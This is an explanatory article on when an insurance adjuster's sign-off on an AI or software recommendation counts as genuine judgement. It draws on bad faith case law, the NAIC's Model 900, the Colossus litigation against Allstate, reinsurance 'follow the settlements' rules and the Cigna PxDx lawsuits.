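# When an adjuster's sign-off on an AI-assisted insurance claim decision counts as genuine judgement

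## How does software shape a claim decision before an adjuster signs it?

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss under a policy. After a burst pipe or a car crash, the insurer must find out what happened, decide whether the policy covers it, estimate the cost of the damage, and then pay in full, pay in part or refuse. An adjuster, who is an employee or contractor of the insurer, does this work and either decides what to pay or recommends an amount.

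Software now does much of the preparation for a claim decision. It sorts incoming claims, scores them for fraud, estimates repair costs, summarises long files and drafts letters, and some systems also recommend what to pay. An adjuster usually still has to approve the result, and this recorded approval, the sign-off, turns a recommendation into the insurer's decision. The industry calls this arrangement a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before an automated output takes effect.

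Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, reported that "a human is in the loop" was the most consistent answer he got to questions about how companies govern AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026), through which American state insurance supervisors coordinate their work, recorded his remark in its minutes of an August meeting. The value of that answer depends on how much the adjuster still had to decide when the software's recommendation arrived.

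### From first report to payment

A claim begins with the first notice of loss, when the policyholder phones, fills in a form or types to a chatbot. The insurer then has to judge how urgent and complicated the claim is and who should handle it. At Lemonade, an American insurer that sells home, renters', pet and car cover mainly through an app, a chatbot takes 96% of first notices without staff, according to Lemonade's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual filing for investors. The same program passes claims that it is not authorised to settle, or that raise concerns, to employees chosen by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

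Adjusters have to deal with the software's routing errors. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) describes the complaints of Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a large insurer when it brought in AI for first reports. He said the tool often put claims in the wrong category, so adjusters had to transfer the files and work around faulty summaries. Routing also determines which claims a specialist ever looks at, as a billing executive said of health insurers in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

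The adjuster then investigates the claim, and the law expects the investigation to be reasonable. The adjuster decides whether to visit, whom to interview, which records to request, whether to bring in a plumber or an engineer, and when the file holds enough to decide on. At this stage, fraud models compare the claim with earlier ones and flag it if it looks suspicious. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports from an NAIC survey that home insurers use these models mostly to refer claims for further investigation, and that 26 of the insurers surveyed used models to look for organised crime rings. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) describes insurers that use low fraud scores to fast-track claims. A high score delays payment and places the claimant under suspicion before anyone has refused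 the claim.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* credits ClaimsGenAI, a tool from the reinsurer Swiss Re, with over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. That count would include any false alerts, so it is little evidence that the suspicions were justified.

In coverage analysis, the adjuster decides whether the policy was in force, whether it insures this kind of loss and whether an exclusion applies. The answer often depends on a single disputed fact, such as whether water escaped in one afternoon or over several months. Lemonade's internal claims system shows staff instructions for the next steps, alerts of suspicious activity and, "when possible", a coverage determination. An employee can therefore see the system's answer on coverage before analysing the claim themselves.

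Insurers have used software for valuation longer than for any other step. For a damaged building, the adjuster decides what needs repair, what needs replacing and what each item costs. Property insurers have long used estimating programs such as Xactimate for the pricing. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) describes newer image models that use photographs to produce line-by-line repair estimates, recommend repair or replacement, and help decide whether a car is a total loss. For an injured person, the adjuster weighs medical bills, lost earnings, pain and what a court might award. Injury-valuation software suggests a value or range based on the injuries and treatment that someone has coded from the records, so the figure leaves out any injury that nobody coded.

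The offer and the letter come last. The adjuster decides what to propose, how far to negotiate and how to explain any refusal. Voltaire is a drafting tool for property and liability insurers. According to its maker's account in Coverager, the adjuster supplies the items and the reasons, and the tool finds the policy language and assembles a draft. The homeowner may receive exactly the same letter if software supplies the reasons and the adjuster approves the wording.

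An American car claim takes an average of 22.3 days and a home claim around 23.9, according to Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026). Insurers buy the software largely because delay costs them money and annoys customers.

### What each kind of output leaves to check

Some claims software applies fixed rules that a person wrote in advance, so the same inputs always give the same result. An insurer might send every water claim reported more than two weeks after the loss to a specialist. An adjuster who doubts the result can ask to see the rule. The adjuster should check whether the inputs are right (the date, the room measurements, the list of damaged items), whether the rule matches the policy, and whether the claim has a feature the rule's author didn't consider.

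Machine-learning models instead use patterns in past data to make predictions, such as the probability of fraud or the likely repair cost, and there may be no rule that anyone can read. A model that is accurate across ten thousand claims can still be wrong about a particular one. A fraud score is based on similar claims, so the adjuster still has to find evidence about this claimant. When a model estimates damage from photographs, the adjuster adds most by checking what they don't show, such as the wall behind the cabinets. A model trained on past payments can also reproduce any habit of underpaying a certain kind of loss.

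Imsirovic warned that generative AI's output "can sound confident when it is wrong". An adjuster can only reliably check a summary against the document it summarises. Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster whom TechSpot cites, said that a smudge on an attorney's document can lead the software to invent content, and that a summary that leaves out an important detail from a medical report can lead to the wrong payment. An adjuster can catch both errors by going back to the records, but the insurer uses summaries so that adjusters don't have to read several hundred pages.

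The wording of a request also affects the answer. *Implementing AI in Claims* (O'Brien, Wendland and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a claims seminar run by the reinsurer Gen Re, shows a chatbot's answers to two requests about the same new claim. A plain request for help evaluating it produced a discussion of the facts and some follow-up questions. The other request, from a claims executive worried about "nuclear verdicts" (enormous jury awards), produced a plan for escalating the claim and a discussion of Pennsylvania's law on liability for serving alcohol. An adjuster who sees only the answer can't tell how the request was worded.

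Real products mix these methods. O'Brien and colleagues also described a tool that reads reinsurance contracts in eleven steps. In some steps, a language model rewrites passages so that they stand alone, classifies clauses, detects exclusions and summarises. In others, ordinary code discards fragments, reruns a step that attached too many labels, or compares an extracted detail with an outside database. A vendor could build a claims tool the same way. If the rewriting step garbles a sentence, every later step works from the garbled version, and the person at the end still sees a tidy result.

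A newer class, agentic AI, can carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as updating records and moving a claim along. Imsirovic told the supervisors that such systems were still mostly in early pilots. Allianz Partners is one exception. PYMNTS reports that it used agentic tools to cut claims processing from days to minutes, while people still made the decisions.

### How common the tools are

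The best figures come from the NAIC's surveys, though they are dated. Of 193 motor insurers surveyed in 2021, 70% used AI or machine learning in claims, according to the NAIC. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* lists 135 companies with models in use and 20 with models under construction, which together make up the 80% that Cole and colleagues report as using, planning or exploring the technology. The gap is smaller among home insurers, with 54% of 194 companies using it in claims, according to Gaffney, and 60% using, planning or exploring it.

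In the newest survey, the NAIC (2025) found that 86 of 93 health insurers were using AI somewhere in the business, planning to use it or exploring it, though Cole and colleagues give 78 for the same survey. Cole and colleagues count 50 of the 93 as using AI to decide claims, or planning or exploring that use.

Insurers use models for very different tasks in claims. Among motor insurers, 96 used them to give adjusters information, 58 to assign claims, 55 to estimate losses from images and 50 to determine settlement amounts. Home insurers were far more cautious about using models to set payments. Only two did so, while 44 used models for triage, 44 for subrogation (recovering a payment from whoever caused the loss) and 36 for images. A couple were researching models for approving or denying claims.

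The NAIC also asked how much the models decide. NAIC's *AI/ML Field Formatting Instructions* offered three main labels. "Automation" meant no human intervention on execution, "augmentation" meant a model that suggests an answer to the person deciding, and "support" meant a model that gives information without suggesting a decision. Home insurers, which chose the labels themselves, put over 60% of their triage and subrogation models under augmentation and over 60% of their image models under support. The support label is open to some doubt, because an adjuster can treat a repair cost that a model estimates from photographs as either information or a suggested answer.

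These surveys count companies, not claims, so an insurer with one small pilot counts as much as one that runs every file through a model. The motor and home surveys also left out simpler statistical models and covered only insurers above a premium threshold. Both predate much of the industry's move into generative AI. More recent evidence is thinner. AM Best announced that nearly 60% of the more than 150 insurers and managing agents it surveyed in 2026 expected AI to transform their business models within one to three years. That forecast is about whole businesses and gives little evidence of who decides claims today.

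Straight-through processing means handling a claim from report to payment with no human decision, and Lemonade is the best-known example. Lemonade reported that "roughly 55% of our claims were automated" at the end of 2025, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. The company says greater efficiency in its pet insurance cut the cost of handling a claim from $65 to $14.

Schwarcz describes the 55% as a share of claim approvals, but the company's sentence refers to claims, without separating those it paid from those it refused. The denominator could therefore be approvals or all claims, and neither reading supports a conclusion about automated denials. Property and motor insurers generally maintain that they reserve full automation for easy approvals and that trained people decide anything that might hurt the policyholder. Schwarcz notes that insurers and vendors disclose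 too little about their workflows for outsiders to test this.

Approval and denial are also less distinct than they appear in the statistics, because a claim is recorded as a payment even if the insurer pays only 40% of the amount requested.

### An invented claim: the kitchen leak

In an invented case, a homeowner finds a leak in the kitchen and claims $23,000 for the floor, wall and cabinets. She sends photographs through the insurer's app. The insurer's AI system recommends paying $9,400. It treats the cabinet damage as long-term seepage, which her policy excludes, and attaches a short summary and a draft letter. An adjuster opens the recommendation and approves it 40 seconds later. The homeowner receives $9,400 and a letter with a person's name at the bottom.

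The recommendation may be right, because cabinets can rot slowly under a dripping pipe, and many home policies that cover a sudden escape of water exclude damage that builds up over weeks or months. But the $13,600 difference depends largely on when the leak began, and a photograph of stained wood is weak evidence of that. To find out, an adjuster could ask the homeowner when she last saw the cabinets dry, or speak to the plumber who fixed the pipe.

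Review is nominal when the person who signs did not, or could not, assess the claim independently of the recommendation. Genuine review needs a competent person who considers the facts and the policy, can disagree with the recommendation, and can give reasons for the result. Imsirovic put a similar test to the supervisors when he discussed claim summaries, asking whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the output. Schwarcz also considers design, asking whether the reviewer could "realistically do anything other than agree".

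A 40-second review looks bad on any of these tests, but it doesn't prove that the adjuster exercised no judgement. If the adjuster had inspected the kitchen the day before and already concluded that the rot was old, 40 seconds might be plenty. If nobody at the insurer spent any other time on the claim, then the date of the leak came from a model's analysis of photographs, and the adjuster only signed the decision. The insurer's records could show the same approval in both cases, so they may not reveal whose judgement denied the homeowner the other $13,600.

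## What does good faith require of an adjuster who relies on software?

The homeowner in the kitchen-leak example might sue her insurer over the missing $13,600. American courts generally treat an insurance policy as including an unwritten promise that each side will deal fairly with the other, and an insurer that breaks this promise acts in bad faith. Judges developed the tests for bad faith with human adjusters in mind, and the tests depend mainly on whether the insurer had a reasonable basis for its decision and on what it knew. Whether the adjuster really thought about the claim is evidence on those two points, so a 40-second approval can matter a good deal in one state and hardly at all in another.

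### Why contract damages deter too little

She is making a first-party claim, which means she is claiming under her own policy for her own loss. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay such a claim keeps the money if the policyholder gives up. If the policyholder sues and wins, ordinary contract law makes the insurer pay little more than it originally owed. Schwarcz calls this a "one-sided gamble" in the insurer's favour.

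Suppose an insurer withholds $13,600 that it owes to each of five homeowners, and only one of them sues and wins. The insurer must pay that homeowner $13,600, plus any interest and legal costs, but it keeps the other $54,400. Schwarcz doubts that competition corrects this, because buyers can't easily compare how insurers treat claims, can't buy a contractual guarantee of fair handling, and often can't tell whether a refusal was justified. Bad faith law makes a wrongful refusal more expensive by letting the policyholder also recover damages for other harm, such as emotional distress, and punitive damages in serious cases.

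*Good Faith as a Matter of Law* (2023), which puts the insurers' case, argues that other policyholders pay for those awards and defends a "good faith right to be wrong". Courts partly meet this objection with the "fairly debatable" test. An insurer may contest a claim without acting in bad faith if there is a reasonable argument over whether it owes the money, even if a court later decides that it did.

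In many states, the policyholder must also prove that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for denying the claim, or recklessly disregarded that possibility. In *Young v. Allstate Insurance Company* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona treated the reasonableness of the insurer's conduct as an objective question and its knowledge or recklessness as a subjective one.

Software complicates the subjective question of whether the insurer knew its refusal was baseless. An adjuster who approves a recommended refusal in 40 seconds knows very little about the claim, and so probably doesn't know that the refusal is baseless. It would be odd if this ignorance protected the insurer, and recklessness is the more likely basis for holding it responsible. An insurer that had seen its model mistake fresh water damage for old seepage, and kept using it without checks, would struggle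 to defend the next such refusal as an honest mistake.

### When the process was poor but the answer was right

A growing number of state courts distinguish substantive bad faith, which concerns the decision itself, from procedural bad faith, which concerns how the insurer reached it. The usual procedural complaint is a slow or thin investigation. Schwarcz's other examples include unfounded fraud accusations and claims handling that burdens some racial or ethnic groups more than others.

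In almost every state, however, a policyholder can't win on procedure alone. Courts commonly require that the insurer's decision was at least wrong, a rule for which Schwarcz cites *Walker v. Life Insurance Company of North America* (11th Circuit, 2023). Courts in some stricter states use procedural failings only to support a case of substantive bad faith, for instance as evidence that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing the claim. Schwarcz's example is *Bellville v. Farm Bureau* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2005).

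Washington's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Coventry Associates v. American States* (1998). It held that a policyholder may sue over a bad faith investigation "regardless of whether the insurer was ultimately correct" about coverage. Schwarcz counts only a handful of states in this group, and argues that courts elsewhere should give procedure more weight when insurers automate.

In the kitchen leak example, if the cabinets had been rotting for months, the homeowner would lose in most states, however little the adjuster did, but in Washington she could still sue over the investigation. If the pipe had burst that week, the lack of investigation would help her almost anywhere, because it suggests that the insurer didn't care whether it was right.

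In *Zilisch v. State Farm* (2000), the Arizona Supreme Court held that an insurer must do more than make a fairly debatable offer. It must also investigate adequately, evaluate the claim reasonably and pay promptly, and it may not make low offers in the hope that the policyholder will settle for less. The insurer had offered $55,000 under a policy with a $100,000 limit, and arbitrators valued the injuries at $387,500. The court rejected an appeals court's reasoning that nothing else about the handling mattered if the final offer was fairly debatable.

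The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona applied *Zilisch* in *Young*. An uninsured driver had rear-ended Sabrina Young's car, and she claimed under her uninsured motorist cover, which pays a policyholder for injuries that such a driver causes. Allstate offered her $4,683.48, exactly the sum of the $4,407.45 in medical bills and $276.03 in lost wages that, by her account, it had already accepted. That would leave nothing for pain and suffering. Allstate's adjusters and evaluator testified that the offer did include something for pain and suffering, but they gave different amounts. Arbitrators later awarded her $9,000. The court refused to rule for either side on the handling of the claim without a trial, partly because the testimony conflicted with documents in the claim file.

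A similar conflict could arise for any adjuster who claims to have exercised judgement over a figure that software produced. If the amount in the letter matches the program's figure to the dollar, the file needs other evidence that the adjuster weighed the claim.

The court also quoted an earlier Arizona ruling on which disputes call for this scrutiny. If an insurer accepts the policyholder's version of events and reasonably reads the policy as excluding the loss, it has nothing left to investigate. The homeowner's insurer does have something to investigate, because the seepage exclusion applies only if the leak was old, and she presumably says it wasn't. But Allstate relied on an Arizona appeals decision under which a poor investigation matters only if a better one would have turned up relevant facts. If that rule applied to her claim, she would need to show what her plumber would have told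 the adjuster.

### The duties in Model 900

The NAIC drafts model laws that states can adopt, often with changes. Its Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, known as Model 900, lists conduct that state supervisors can punish. The list includes "refusing to pay claims without conducting a reasonable investigation" and failing to adopt and implement reasonable standards for investigating and settling claims promptly.

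The duty to investigate applies to each claim, whether a person or software prepares it. For the kitchen leak, a supervisor could ask what anyone did to date the damage besides looking at photographs. The duty to have reasonable standards applies to the insurer's instructions to its staff, such as when adjusters must visit or what evidence they need before applying a seepage exclusion. An insurer that buys a damage model and gives its adjusters no guidance on when to distrust it would struggle to show that its standards were reasonable, even if most of its payments were correct.

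Under the model act, a listed practice is improper if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, or so often that it amounts to a general business practice. Frequency is normally hard to prove against a company with thousands of adjusters who vary in how careful they are. It is easier to prove when software handles every photograph-based refusal the same way, because a step missing from one file is probably missing from all of them.

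### Liability claims and the duty to settle within limits

Liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder has injured. The insurer usually controls the defence and decides whether to settle, but the policyholder owes any part of a judgment above the policy limit. This gives the insurer a reason to risk a trial. If an injured driver offers to settle for the $50,000 policy limit and the insurer refuses and loses at trial, it owes no more than $50,000 under the policy, and the policyholder owes the rest. Courts therefore require insurers to consider such offers in good faith, and an insurer that doesn't may have to pay the whole judgment.

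A low valuation alone does not prove bad faith. Gregoy and Leininger (2025), in *Disagreements over claim value are not per se bad faith*, describe *Davis v. State Farm*, a federal case in Florida. The claimant had repeatedly demanded the $50,000 limit after a 2020 collision and later obtained a $3 million consent judgment against State Farm's customer. The court ruled for State Farm, finding that the insurer hadn't learned how severe the injuries were, or that doctors had recommended surgery, until after the claimant sued.

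The timing of information matters just as much when a program values the injury. A range an adjuster obtained in March is out of date once a surgeon recommends an operation in June. Somebody has to read the new report, enter it and reconsider the offer before the deadline. An adjuster who treats the March range as settled puts the policyholder's own money at risk.

### When an expert's report protects the insurer

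Adjusters relied on engineers, doctors and fire investigators long before they relied on software. A qualified expert's opinion usually helps the insurer because it gives the decision a reasonable basis, even if the policyholder's expert disagrees. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, accepted this in *Guebara v. Allstate* (2001). It also said a jury might still find bad faith if, for example, the insurer chose its experts dishonestly, the experts acted unreasonably or the insurer failed to investigate thoroughly.

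*State Farm Lloyds v. Nicolau*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1997, is closer to the kitchen leak. The homeowners blamed a plumbing leak for damage to their foundations, and State Farm refused the claim, relying on an engineering firm's report. There was evidence that the firm did most of its work for insurers and generally doubted that such leaks could damage foundations. The court upheld the jury's finding of bad faith, reasoning that a report doesn't protect an insurer if the expert didn't prepare it objectively or the insurer relied on it unreasonably.

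Insurers can also go wrong by ignoring an expert. Schwarcz cites *Riley v. Travelers* (2019), in which Travelers accused a homeowner of trying to burn down his house, although a fire official had concluded that the fire was accidental. Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld a $1.5 million award to the homeowner for breach of contract and emotional distress.

The reasoning in *Nicolau* applies fairly well to software. A model that its owner has tuned to produce low figures resembles an engineer who always finds for the insurer. Reliance can be unreasonable even when the model is sound, for example if the photographs are too dark to show the back of the cabinet. The adjuster's position is harder with software, though, because many models can't be questioned as an engineer can. An adjuster can ask an engineer why he thinks the rot is old, and the homeowner's lawyer can cross-examine the engineer,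 but with many models neither can get a comparable answer.

Courts have been fairly relaxed about ordinary claims software. LGWM Law's *AI Claims Handling and Bad Faith Litigation* traces the dispute to a 1984 Alabama case, *Blue Cross v. Granger*, in which the court declined to penalise an insurer merely for computerising its claims system when a claim had gone wrong without any intentional act by the insurer. In *Sands v. State Farm* (2018), a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted the insurer's use of Xactimate, the repair-pricing program, because it is standard in the industry. That is a good answer to a complaint about prices, but it doesn't help with a dispute over which items belong on the list, such as the homeowner's dispute over the cabinets.

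*Lewis v. Allstate* (2016) went partly the other way. A federal court in Arizona refused to rule for Allstate without a trial on an allegation that it had relied solely on its computer system to set policy limits that later looked too low to rebuild the house. The case was about the amount of cover, so it bears only indirectly on assessing a loss, but the court evidently thought that relying solely on a program could be unreasonable.

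Claims Journal (2020) reports a dispute over Mitchell Decision Point, a program that prices medical bills. The policyholder in *Benson v. Allstate* argued that Allstate had acted in bad faith by using the program to value his injury claim, and he asked a federal judge in Denver to rule so without a trial. The judge refused, the second time in a year that a federal judge had rejected such an argument in a Colorado case. The judge did not rule that Allstate had acted properly, so *Benson* supports insurers less than a win at trial would.

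None of these programs was AI in the current sense. The closest disputes over AI are the health insurance lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna.

### How Colossus valued an injury

Colossus, a program that many large motor insurers adopted in the 1990s to value injury claims, has the most extensive court record of any claims software. Plitt (2013), in *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*, compares it to "round-tabling", in which an insurer's most experienced staff meet to agree what an injury is worth by looking at settlements and jury verdicts in similar cases. Colossus was meant to give every adjuster the valuation that such a meeting would produce.

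The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) contains the findings of a multistate examination of Allstate, including details of how the Colossus program worked. An adjuster answered a series of prompts about the injury, treatment and prognosis. Colossus used about 600 injury profiles and some 10,000 rules to assign the injury "trauma severity points". It then used a curve to convert the points into a dollar range for general damages, which compensate for harm that has no bill, such as pain. The adjuster separately entered medical costs, lost wages and the claimant's share of any blame, and the program added or subtracted these without assessing them.

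Allstate converted points to dollars using a curve that it periodically fitted to recent settlements in each of 119 regions across the country. This process, called tuning, set the value of every injury in a region, and adjusters had no part in it.

Romano and Hunter (2012) explain in *Low Ball* how an insurer could abuse this. Mark Romano was Allstate's top Colossus expert before he joined the Consumer Federation of America, which published the report. He and Hunter describe insurers lowering the curve by a fixed percentage, or leaving jury verdicts and other expensive claims out of the sample. An insurer could also skew the inputs by encouraging adjusters to code an injury as resolved when the records suggested further treatment, or by forbidding them to enter likely future medical visits.

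They write from inside knowledge and as consumer advocates. Their list shows what the program allowed insurers to do, not how often insurers did it. They add that vendors sold Colossus and its rivals on the promise of cutting settlements by 20%, and a buyer who expects that saving has a motive to make sure it happens.

### *Milhone* and the offer above the range

In *Milhone v. Allstate* (2003), a man injured in a car accident demanded $18,600 from his own insurer, Allstate, which valued his claim with Colossus. Plitt says the adjuster's first offer was below the program's range and a later one was inside it, while LGWM Law says the first offer was inside it. Both say the final offer was above the range. The claimant refused it, arbitrators awarded him $9,000, and he sued for bad faith. He argued that the adjuster had to follow Colossus and that its formula did not account for how an injury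 affects a particular person.

The federal court in Arizona ruled for Allstate without a trial. It reasoned that Colossus hadn't bound the adjuster, since he had offered more than the range, and that adjusters could overcome any fault in the program by changing the amount by hand.

*Kosierowski v. Allstate* (1999), from Pennsylvania, is a clearer example of an adjuster thinking independently. Colossus first valued the claim at $11,624 to $13,824. The adjuster thought it was worth $50,000 to $60,000, and Allstate offered $50,000 the same day. Two days later, a second run with different variables added gave a range of $50,760 to $61,060. The claimant eventually accepted $80,000 but kept his right to sue for bad faith. The court held that the alleged flaws in Colossus were irrelevant because the adjuster had consistently used his own judgement.

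The program's figure more than quadrupled on the second run, after someone gave it more information. The claimant avoided a very low offer only because the adjuster had formed a view without the program. An adjuster who had started from the program's answer would have had little reason to run it again.

*Milhone* gives insurers a convenient test, since a court can easily check whether an offer went above the program's range. Plitt, who has long experience of coverage disputes, thinks it is the wrong test. Most claims will fall inside the range, and an adjuster who considers a claim carefully and agrees with the program hasn't done anything wrong. He would require the claimant to produce evidence of bad faith beyond a failure to deviate. That seems right, but a more troubling weakness is that the test could clear an adjuster who went above the range without considering the claim carefully.

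An adjuster can go above Colossus's range and still offer too little. Suppose an honestly tuned Colossus would value a neck injury at $8,000 to $10,000, but the insurer has lowered all its values by 20%, so it shows $6,400 to $8,000. An adjuster who takes the claimant's side might use what they know about the claimant to justify an offer of $8,500. That is above the program's top figure but below the $9,000 midpoint of the honest range, and the adjuster can't correct for the reduction unless someone tells them about it.

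Plitt's advice on record-keeping is more useful than the deviation test. He suggests the adjuster write down which medical findings mattered, what information was missing, how the doctors disagreed and why a particular figure within the range was right. Those notes are hard to write without reading the file. He also recommends a note that Colossus is only a tool and that nobody has to follow it, but an adjuster could paste that note into every file without reading any of them.

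Policyholders have had more trouble challenging an insurer's whole system than one adjuster's work. Sabrina Young also alleged "institutional" bad faith, based on the redesign of Allstate's claims process in the 1990s. The court rejected that part of her case without a trial. It found no evidence that the redesign was anything other than sound business practice, or that the practices she objected to had affected her claim.

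That ruling came five years before Allstate released the presentations the consultancy McKinsey had prepared for the redesign. In *Protecting Policyholders as AI Is Developed for Insurance Claims Handling*, Gilinsky and Marlow (2024), who represent policyholders, quote a slide that described a "zero-sum economic game" in which Allstate would gain and others would lose. They say Allstate eventually paid millions in damages and penalties. The slides are better evidence of motive than anything the court mentioned in *Young*, but a claimant would still have to connect them to the offer she received.

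### The regulators' settlement with Allstate

State regulators had access that individual claimants lacked. Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the examination, which began in 2009. Their examiner spent over 8,500 hours on it, reviewing more than a million pages (including some of the McKinsey documents), interviewing over 40 current and former claims employees, and analysing data on nearly two million injury claims.

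The supervisors "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", according to the Idaho Department of Insurance. They found no impropriety in any particular tuning, though they wanted managers to oversee more closely how Allstate chose claims for the sample. This is the best evidence in Allstate's favour, but the supervisors decided not to review individual claim files, so they made no finding on whether Allstate had paid any particular person properly. Aggregate data wouldn't easily reveal that an adjuster had coded a lasting injury as resolved.

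The examination also found that Allstate used Colossus on about half of its motor injury claims, and settled over 90% of those within an "Evaluation Range". After the adjuster had investigated, an experienced employee called an Evaluation Consultant reviewed the file and chose this range in consultation with the adjuster. How much judgement went into a settlement therefore depended heavily on how closely the consultant's range followed the program's. The 90% figure doesn't measure that, so it can't be read as the share of settlements that simply followed the software.

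Under the 2010 agreement, Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and paid $10 million into a fund, mostly to train examiners to monitor claims software. None of the money went to claimants as compensation. Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to audit its use, and not to reward staff for settling above or below the program's value. It also promised not to adopt any rule requiring staff to settle "based solely" on that value. Because this promise covered only company rules, an adjuster who chose to accept the program's figure every time would not have put Allstate in breach.

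### What a reinsurer must accept

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, so a reinsurer may have to pay part of a settlement it took no part in. Under a principle known as "follow the settlements", the reinsurer must accept the insurer's good-faith claim decisions. IRMI, an American publisher of insurance reference material, says the principle is meant to stop the parties from disputing every claim a second time. Some American courts apply it even when the reinsurance contract doesn't mention it, but most require a clause.

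The reinsurer's duty applies only if the insurer acted reasonably and in good faith and the payment falls within the policies. New York's highest court examined these limits in *U.S. Fidelity & Guaranty v. American Re-Insurance* (2013), a dispute over asbestos claims. The reinsurers paid only the part of each loss above $100,000, and the insurer's own policies stopped at $200,000 per claimant. The insurer could therefore pass on half of a claim it valued at $200,000, but none of one it valued below $100,000.

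The court held that an insurer may choose the most favourable of several reasonable ways to divide a settlement, but the division must be one that the parties might have reached in arm's-length negotiations if there had been no reinsurance. A court that defers to the insurer's choice can therefore still examine the result.

English law reaches a similar result in a different way, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Must Reinsurers Follow Their Cedants' Covid-19 Related Claim Settlements?* (2020) explains. Under *Insurance Company of Africa v. Scor*, the leading case on full follow clauses, the claim as the insurer recognised it must at least arguably fall within the reinsurance, and the insurer must have acted honestly and taken "all proper and businesslike steps" in settling it. The law firm gives hiring a competent loss adjuster and supervising them adequately as an example of good practice.

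Some English reinsurance contracts are stricter and bind the reinsurer only if the loss really falls within both the original policy and the reinsurance, so businesslike conduct by the insurer is not enough. In *Commercial Union v. NRG*, an insurer had settled a claim over the Exxon Valdez oil spill because its Texan lawyer advised that it had an arguable defence but would lose before a Texas jury. The Court of Appeal held that the reinsurer could still dispute whether the insurer had been liable at all. Under such a clause, a model's recommendation won't bind a reinsurer any more than careful legal advice does.

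None of these reinsurance cases involved AI or automated settlement, so they apply only by analogy. The *Scor* conditions don't require a person to approve each payment. An insurer could argue that it took businesslike steps by testing the software, limiting what the software could pay, and having staff check a sample of its settlements. That would resemble hiring a competent loss adjuster and supervising the work. A reinsurer could reply that a loss adjuster visits the house, and that an insurer that pays on photographs alone hasn't found out whether there was a serious possibility of cover.

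Software that wrongly refuses to pay for the homeowner's cabinets harms her, but a reinsurer is more exposed to software that wrongly approves many such claims. Policyholders have less reason to resist instant approvals than any other form of automation, yet after a large storm these approvals could produce thousands of small payments that add up to one reinsurance claim. An insurer that wants to recover that money from its reinsurer therefore has its own reason to keep evidence of how the system checked that each loss was covered.

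Refusing a claim can also affect what an insurer recovers from its reinsurer, if the refusal leads to a bad faith claim. In the New York case, the people suing the insurer had accused it of bad faith. The reinsurance didn't cover liability for bad faith, but the insurer attributed none of the settlement to those accusations. New York Appellate Digest's *A follow the settlement clause in a reinsurance treaty requires deference* (2013) quotes the court's conclusion that a trial had to decide whether this was reasonable. An insurer that pays extra to settle a complaint about rubber-stamped refusals may have to cover that part of the settlement itself.

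## What happened when sign-off was challenged as nominal?

Since 2023, policyholders have sued three large American health insurers, Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, alleging that software decided their claims and that the people who approved the results added little or nothing. Federal law blocks most state bad faith claims in these cases, so the plaintiffs have mainly argued that the insurer broke its promise about who would decide. None of the three cases has reached trial, and the judges have mostly ruled on whether the alleged conduct would break a contract or a law.

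### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx system checks bills for treatment against preset criteria. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that the company's doctors use it to deny claims "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time" without opening the patients' files.

The best-known figures come from the investigative news organisation ProPublica. According to a summary of its reporting by the benefits broker NFP, Cigna used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At ten minutes each, the same claims would have taken about 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 140 doctors for the two months.

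The average of about a second per claim could include claims that a doctor never looked at. A doctor who studied ten claims in a batch of 1,000 for two minutes each and ignored the other 990 would produce the same figure. The plaintiffs have repeated ProPublica's numbers in court, but no judge has found them accurate.

Cigna disputes the whole account. In *Snyder v. Cigna*, a parallel case in Connecticut, it argued that the plaintiffs relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood how the company handles claims, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). In its answer to the California complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It mainly argued to the California court that doctors made the decisions, because the medical directors who use PxDx to approve or deny claims are doctors.

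A stronger version of that argument is that if a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can decide so once and an insurer can apply the decision to every such claim. Spending ten minutes on each file would then add nothing. This works only if the codes on the bill contain every fact that matters. Cigna's guidelines treat one kind of ultrasound as medically necessary for a woman at increased risk of ovarian cancer, but a billing code may not show that her mother and sister had the disease.

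### Why the Cigna plaintiffs couldn't sue for bad faith

Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and ERISA, a 1974 federal law, governs most private employers' benefit plans. It overrides state laws that "relate to" such a plan. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to state common law on claims handling, including the law of bad faith.

An employee whose plan wrongly refuses to pay for a $5,000 scan can therefore sue for the $5,000 and perhaps her legal costs. She can ask a judge to order the plan to change its practices. But she can't use state bad faith law to recover damages for distress or to punish the insurer, so most of the "one-sided gamble" Schwarcz described remains.

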